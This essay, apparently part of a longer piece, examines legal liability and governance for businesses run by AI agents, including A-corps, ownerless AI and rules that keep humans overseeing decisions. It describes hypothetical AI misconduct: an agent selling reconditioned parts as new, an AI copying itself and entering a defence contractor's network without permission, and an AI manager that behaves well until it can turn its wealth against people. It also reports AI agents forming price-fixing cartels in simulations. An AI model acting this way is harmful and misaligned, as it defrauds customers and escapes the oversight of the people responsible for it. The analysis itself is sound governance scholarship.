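Suppose Toland Pumps pays Brightline, the invented company that runs shops with AI agents, to operate its online parts store. The siblings tell the agent to raise the store's profit. The agent starts selling reconditioned pump seals as new, and 2,000 farmers overpay by $50 each, $100,000 in total. Nobody at Toland or Brightline knows until one of the pumps fails.

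The farmers can probably get their money back from Toland. They paid for new seals and didn't get them, so Toland broke its contracts regardless of what anyone knew. Toland would also struggle to blame the software for the false description. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026), a European Corporate Governance Institute paper, reviews cases in which courts treated an AI's statements as those of the company that used it. In one, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot.

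A claim for fraud is harder, because fraud generally requires someone who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Petrin explains that in Canada and the UK, a company's liability for such wrongs depends on a person's liability. The company is directly liable if that person was senior enough to count as its directing mind, and vicariously liable for people lower down, much as an employer is for its employees. If the farmers can't find a person who committed the fraud, their fraud claim against the company fails too.

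Some American courts have gone further and treated the combined knowledge of several employees as the company's own. Suppose a warehouse clerk knew that the seals were reconditioned and a copywriter knew that the website listed them as new. Together they knew enough for fraud, although neither did alone. But if Brightline's agent handled both the stock and the website, no employee knew either fact, so a court would have no employee knowledge to combine.

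Petrin considers such gaps "possible but likely rare", since victims can usually trace the harm to a company's failure to design, test or supervise its AI properly. He sees two narrow exceptions: harm that nobody taking reasonable care could have foreseen, and offences that require knowledge or intent that no person or company had, as in the fraud at Toland.

This exception matters even if the farmers get refunds, because refunds alone are a weak deterrent. If only a tenth of the farmers notice and complain, Toland returns $10,000 and keeps $90,000. One reason courts can impose heavier penalties for fraud is that many victims never claim. If those penalties require that a human knew about the fraud, a firm can lower its risk by making sure no human looks. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would find it hard to tell a firm that planned not to know from one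 whose owners were merely busy.

### The directors and the supplier

The siblings would have the same defence to a fraud claim as Toland, because they didn't know either. The farmers could instead sue them for carelessness, and a shareholder could claim they had failed in their oversight duty. In both cases it would help the siblings if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

That defence should weaken over time. Petrin argues that once other companies have lost lawsuits over a particular kind of AI harm, directors are on notice and will find it difficult to justify doing nothing. If a court had already ordered another retailer to compensate customers whose AI seller lied to them, the siblings would be expected to ask what their own agent was telling farmers. Courts have said little about what directors owe their companies when they use AI, so boards can use lawsuits against other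 companies as a practical guide to what they should watch.

Petrin concludes that AI does not yet transform fiduciary duties, because these duties can adapt and judges still expect a human to exercise judgment. In the longer run he favours less emphasis on individual fault. A company would have a duty to use AI safely whether or not any particular person made a mistake, and its managers would be accountable mainly for having sound systems and controls.

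Such a change would help the farmers, who would no longer have to find a guilty employee, but it would give the siblings less personal reason to understand what the store was doing. A rule can therefore help victims and still weaken one of the pressures that keep people involved in decisions.

Brightline could be liable if it should have tested its agent for this kind of behaviour. Courts reached different results in the cases Petrin reviews. An American court found that Character Technologies and Google owed a duty to take precautions when releasing a chatbot that, according to the lawsuit, had led a child to suicide. Another ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case over ChatGPT's statements. Courts have given weight to developers' warnings and the care they take to limit errors.

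The closest case to Brightline's is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screened job applicants. The court indicated that the supplier could be liable because employers had delegated a core function, hiring, to its software. Courts might reason similarly about a supplier whose agents do all of a shop's selling, but the decision relied on an anti-discrimination law and may not extend that far.

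The farmers could skip most of these arguments under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Petrin thinks strict liability would be hard to justify across all AI because the risks differ so much between uses, though it may suit particular ones.

### How an A-corp would work

The farmers knew who had sold them the seals, but in the imaginary case that opens *How to Count AIs*, the victim would not know whom to sue. Someone lets Claude speed up a slow home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

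The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein call the link between an AI's act and a human who may have to answer for it "thin" identity. They propose to create this link with the A-corp, a company that AI systems would run and identified humans would own. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and only acts signed with that key, or with a narrower permission derived from it, would bind the company. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue permissions to other AI systems. At the parts store, the manager might allow one agent to read suppliers' prices and another to buy up to $100 worth of parts. When the buying agent placed an order, the supplier's computer would check its signature against a national register within milliseconds. An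 order for $150 would fail because it exceeded the agent's limit. Investigators could also trace the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner.

An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of their job. An A-corp could not do this, because the law would treat every signed act as the company's own. If the manager gave the full key to an untrustworthy agent, the A-corp would be liable for whatever the agent signed with it.

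Owners would normally risk only what they had invested, although courts could hold them personally liable if they had left the A-corp with too little money or used it to hide a fraud. Identifying the owners therefore wouldn't guarantee that victims were paid. If an A-corp with $20,000 defrauded farmers of $100,000, the farmers would know who owned it but could still be $80,000 short.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect many businesses to insist on dealing with registered agents, but they think registration will eventually have to be compulsory. Some people can't insist on it, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, and others won't, such as a money launderer who doesn't want to know who is paying. AI agents that act in public would have to present credentials, and businesses that failed to check them might share liability for the harm.

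The proposal is less clear about how much the public could learn. It requires public records of ownership changes, but it also compares the credentials to a credit card, which a shop can check is valid but only a legal process can trace to its holder. A journalist investigating whether one person owned a thousand A-corps would need public records that identify owners.

The key alone would not solve the problem in the Toland case, because a signature would prove that the A-corp sold the seals but not that it knew they weren't new. A legislature could fix this by passing a law that treats an A-corp as knowing whatever its AI managers know.

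### Why the A-corp is also meant to restrain the AI

Owners can't foresee or check everything an AI agent does, so Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want penalties to influence the AI directly. This can work even if the AI has no feelings, as long as it pursues goals and adjusts its behavior in response to penalties. But the penalty has to fall on the right AI, which requires what they call "thick" identity, a way to tell AI actors apart by their goals.

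They illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to punish both. Two copies of an AI could be related in either way, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

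The A-corp is supposed to make the AI systems sort this out themselves. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and under this plan the A-corp would hold both. Suppose the manager of the parts store aims to expand it but gives the full key to another AI whose goal is to give parts away. The second AI can spend everything, and the manager has no legal complaint. A sensible manager will therefore share broad powers only with systems that have the same goals, and limit the rest to narrow jobs. Managers that get this wrong will run out of money. The surviving A-corps should each act like a single actor with consistent goals, so a fine would hurt the systems responsible.

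This argument relies on economic theory, and tests so far give it limited support. In CEO Arena, most of the simulated companies lost money but few went bankrupt, so the market might take a long time to eliminate badly organised A-corps. Although the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* ran on a single model and shared an assignment, their members still left problems for one another to handle.

Selection would also favour an A-corp that was well organised for fraud, unless the penalties were large enough. If the false sale of seals earns $100,000 and courts catch one such fraud in four, the total penalty must exceed $400,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. An A-corp with $20,000 can't pay that, so the plan would need minimum capital or compulsory insurance to deter this kind of fraud.

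Taking a company's money may also do little to punish the AI that runs it, because the human owner can withdraw the money as dividends, leaving the AI with little to lose. In a footnote, *How to Count AIs* suggests that owners of successful A-corps might let their AI managers spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. This would strengthen the AIs' incentive to obey the law and give them part of what makes ownership valuable, while people remained the legal owners.

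### Deception and disempowerment

An AI manager might behave well for years, build up its A-corp's wealth and then use it against people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that an A-corp keeps this wealth where courts can see and confiscate it. They add that an AI has less reason to rebel if it can pursue its goals lawfully, and that other A-corps would help stop a rebellion because they profit from orderly trade. They don't claim that A-corps alone would solve the problem.

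Their reply works best for an AI weighing a small theft against many years of future business, and less well for one that waits until it can succeed. Courts can seize money only while they can reach it, and nobody can reverse most cryptocurrency transfers. As an A-corp grows, its manager has more to lose by cheating but also more to take. Other A-corps may not be reliable guardians either. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels, which suggests that AI-run companies may sometimes prefer joining a scheme to reporting it.

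They answer the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that automation will produce large profits in any case, and that without A-corps these profits may go to the few companies that develop AI. A government could tax A-corps and support people who lose their jobs. It could also keep AI managers out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it builds a record of trustworthy conduct.

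Limiting growth in this way would do more for human control than taxes would, because taxes give people an income but no say in what the companies do. The limit would have to apply to all of an owner's A-corps combined, or an owner could avoid it by forming several small ones. A larger problem is that the A-corp is meant to let AI systems act without continuous human oversight. If most firms became A-corps, AI systems could direct the economy even if the register showed exactly which people owned it.

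Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes keeping people in control through a holding company. Inside it, an AI would run an operating company with a restricted purpose. The holding company would carry the ultimate liability, and the arrangement would be reversible. Toland Pumps would have something similar if it put the parts store in a subsidiary run by an AI. The siblings could then replace the AI or close the subsidiary, but only if they learned in time that something was wrong. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is under development.

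### Who owns an AI that nobody claims?

A register of owners is little use when an AI's owner has lost it or hidden their connection to it. Fagan would apply old rules of property law to such cases. If people can trace an AI to its creator, the creator should own it and anything it produces, including other AI systems, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. This would reward whoever invested in the AI and give victims someone to sue.

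When nobody can trace an AI's creator, Fagan would usually give ownership to the first party to take custody of it, as the law often does with wild animals. For encrypted software, taking custody would mean gaining decrypted access. He makes an exception for an AI on a server that only one firm uses, which would belong to that firm because the AI probably came from the firm and the firm can switch the server off. A cloud provider such as Amazon would not become the owner just by renting out space, because it doesn't control the program and has no special reason to put it to good use.

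Fagan wants ownership settled quickly so that someone invests in the AI, pays its taxes and is liable for its accidents. Otherwise, he argues, software with no owner could avoid tax and undercut tax-paying competitors. Someone could create an untraceable AI to avoid tax and have it secretly send them the profits.

Capturing an AI sometimes costs more than the AI is worth. Suppose an abandoned accounting program would be worth $50,000 to a new owner, but breaking its encryption costs $80,000. Nobody will try unless a government or charity adds more than $30,000. The payment makes sense if the public gains more from the capture, in taxes or avoided harm, than the payment and the cost of running the scheme combined. For malicious AI that is hard to find, Fagan proposes a bounty for whoever first captures or eliminates it. He would not automatically make the government the owner, because the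 government would have no control until someone captured the AI, and its claim would discourage everyone else from trying.

Unlike a wild animal, a program can keep running elsewhere after someone captures a copy, so a bounty might pay for one copy after another. Fagan also concedes that laws against hacking would have to change to permit capture. An exception for ownerless AI could tempt people to break into a competitor's system and claim it had looked abandoned. A new owner might also hesitate if taking the AI meant paying the people it had already cheated.

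These rules might not cover Ruth's store after she left its LLC with no members. Nobody owns the LLC, but the LLC legally owns the software, so the software still has a traceable owner. To reach such a store, a state would have to deal with the company itself.

### Keeping people in the decision

Other rules could apply before anything goes wrong. They differ in which route to AI control they make harder.

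| Rule | Makes harder | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must sign important decisions | Companies with no humans in any role | Managers who sign without reading | Delays |
| Firms must be able to review a set share of decisions | Delegation that nobody could reverse | Reviewers who trust the AI too much | Wages |
| AI agents must carry identifiers | Anonymous and ownerless agents | Known owners who don't supervise | A register and constant checks |
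| Companies must disclose which decisions AI makes | Control hidden from investors and savers | Any delegation that a firm openly admits | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy |
| The EU's duty of human oversight | Unsupervised AI in areas such as hiring and personal credit | Most pricing, purchasing, investing and voting | Compliance for every covered system |

A signature gives a court somebody to question, but it doesn't close the gap in fraud law. If Daniel Toland approved the website without reading it, he still didn't know that the seals were reconditioned. The rule would do more if signers were responsible for whatever a careful reader would have noticed. They would then take longer and approve less, as the rule intends, but this is also a drawback. It will become a bigger one if AI decisions become better than human ones, and Petrin expects that at some point it may be questionable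 to have a human decide at all.

A minimum review capacity would work somewhat like a bank's reserves, which have to exist before a crisis. Suppose a law required firms to carefully review a random 2 percent of their AI's decisions. If the parts store's AI made 10,000 decisions a day and each review took six minutes, the store would need two and a half full-time reviewers. Toland's rival would have to employ reviewers too, so keeping theirs would no longer put the siblings at a disadvantage.

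Firms would try to reduce the number of decisions counted, for instance by treating a list of 10,000 prices as one decision, and the regulator would have to anticipate this. To preserve people's skills, the law could also require a firm's staff to run part of the business by hand for a few days a year.

Without creating a new kind of company, a provider could give each AI agent an identifier linked to the customer who uses it, and banks and shops could refuse agents without one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object that this would achieve only thin identity, which links an agent to a person, and would give the law no way to punish the AI itself. Thin identity may be most of what matters for keeping owners in charge. However, people can run modified open models on their own computers, so identifiers would work only if most businesses turned unidentified agents away.

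On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents. These companies would have to disclose their automation in their charters and include the word "Automatizada" in their names. Their assets would be available to compensate people harmed by their agents. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the naming rule labels the companies but does not restrain them. They also argue that without a register, digital keys and disclosure of the owners, a victim might never find out which company's agent was responsible.

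They are promoting their own alternative, but the criticism is fair. A supplier who saw a label would still know to ask for payment in advance. The label would become less informative once most companies used AI for most things, and it would then be more useful to know which decisions no person reviews. A rule could also require fund managers to disclose which model recommends their votes. It is the only rule in the table that would help savers discover that several managers were following the same model.

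The EU has already adopted the AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it and, if necessary, override or stop it. According to the National Law Review, the high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. If Toland Pumps opened a branch in Spain, software that ranked job applicants would need human oversight, but software that chose steel suppliers or set pump prices normally would not. The credit rules concern individuals, so they could cover a farmer who borrowed in her own name but not a dealership organised as a company.

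These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and the amendment mostly cosmetic, because it delayed those demands without reducing them.

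When the duty applies to hiring, its value will depend on whether overseers check good software more carefully than the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment did.
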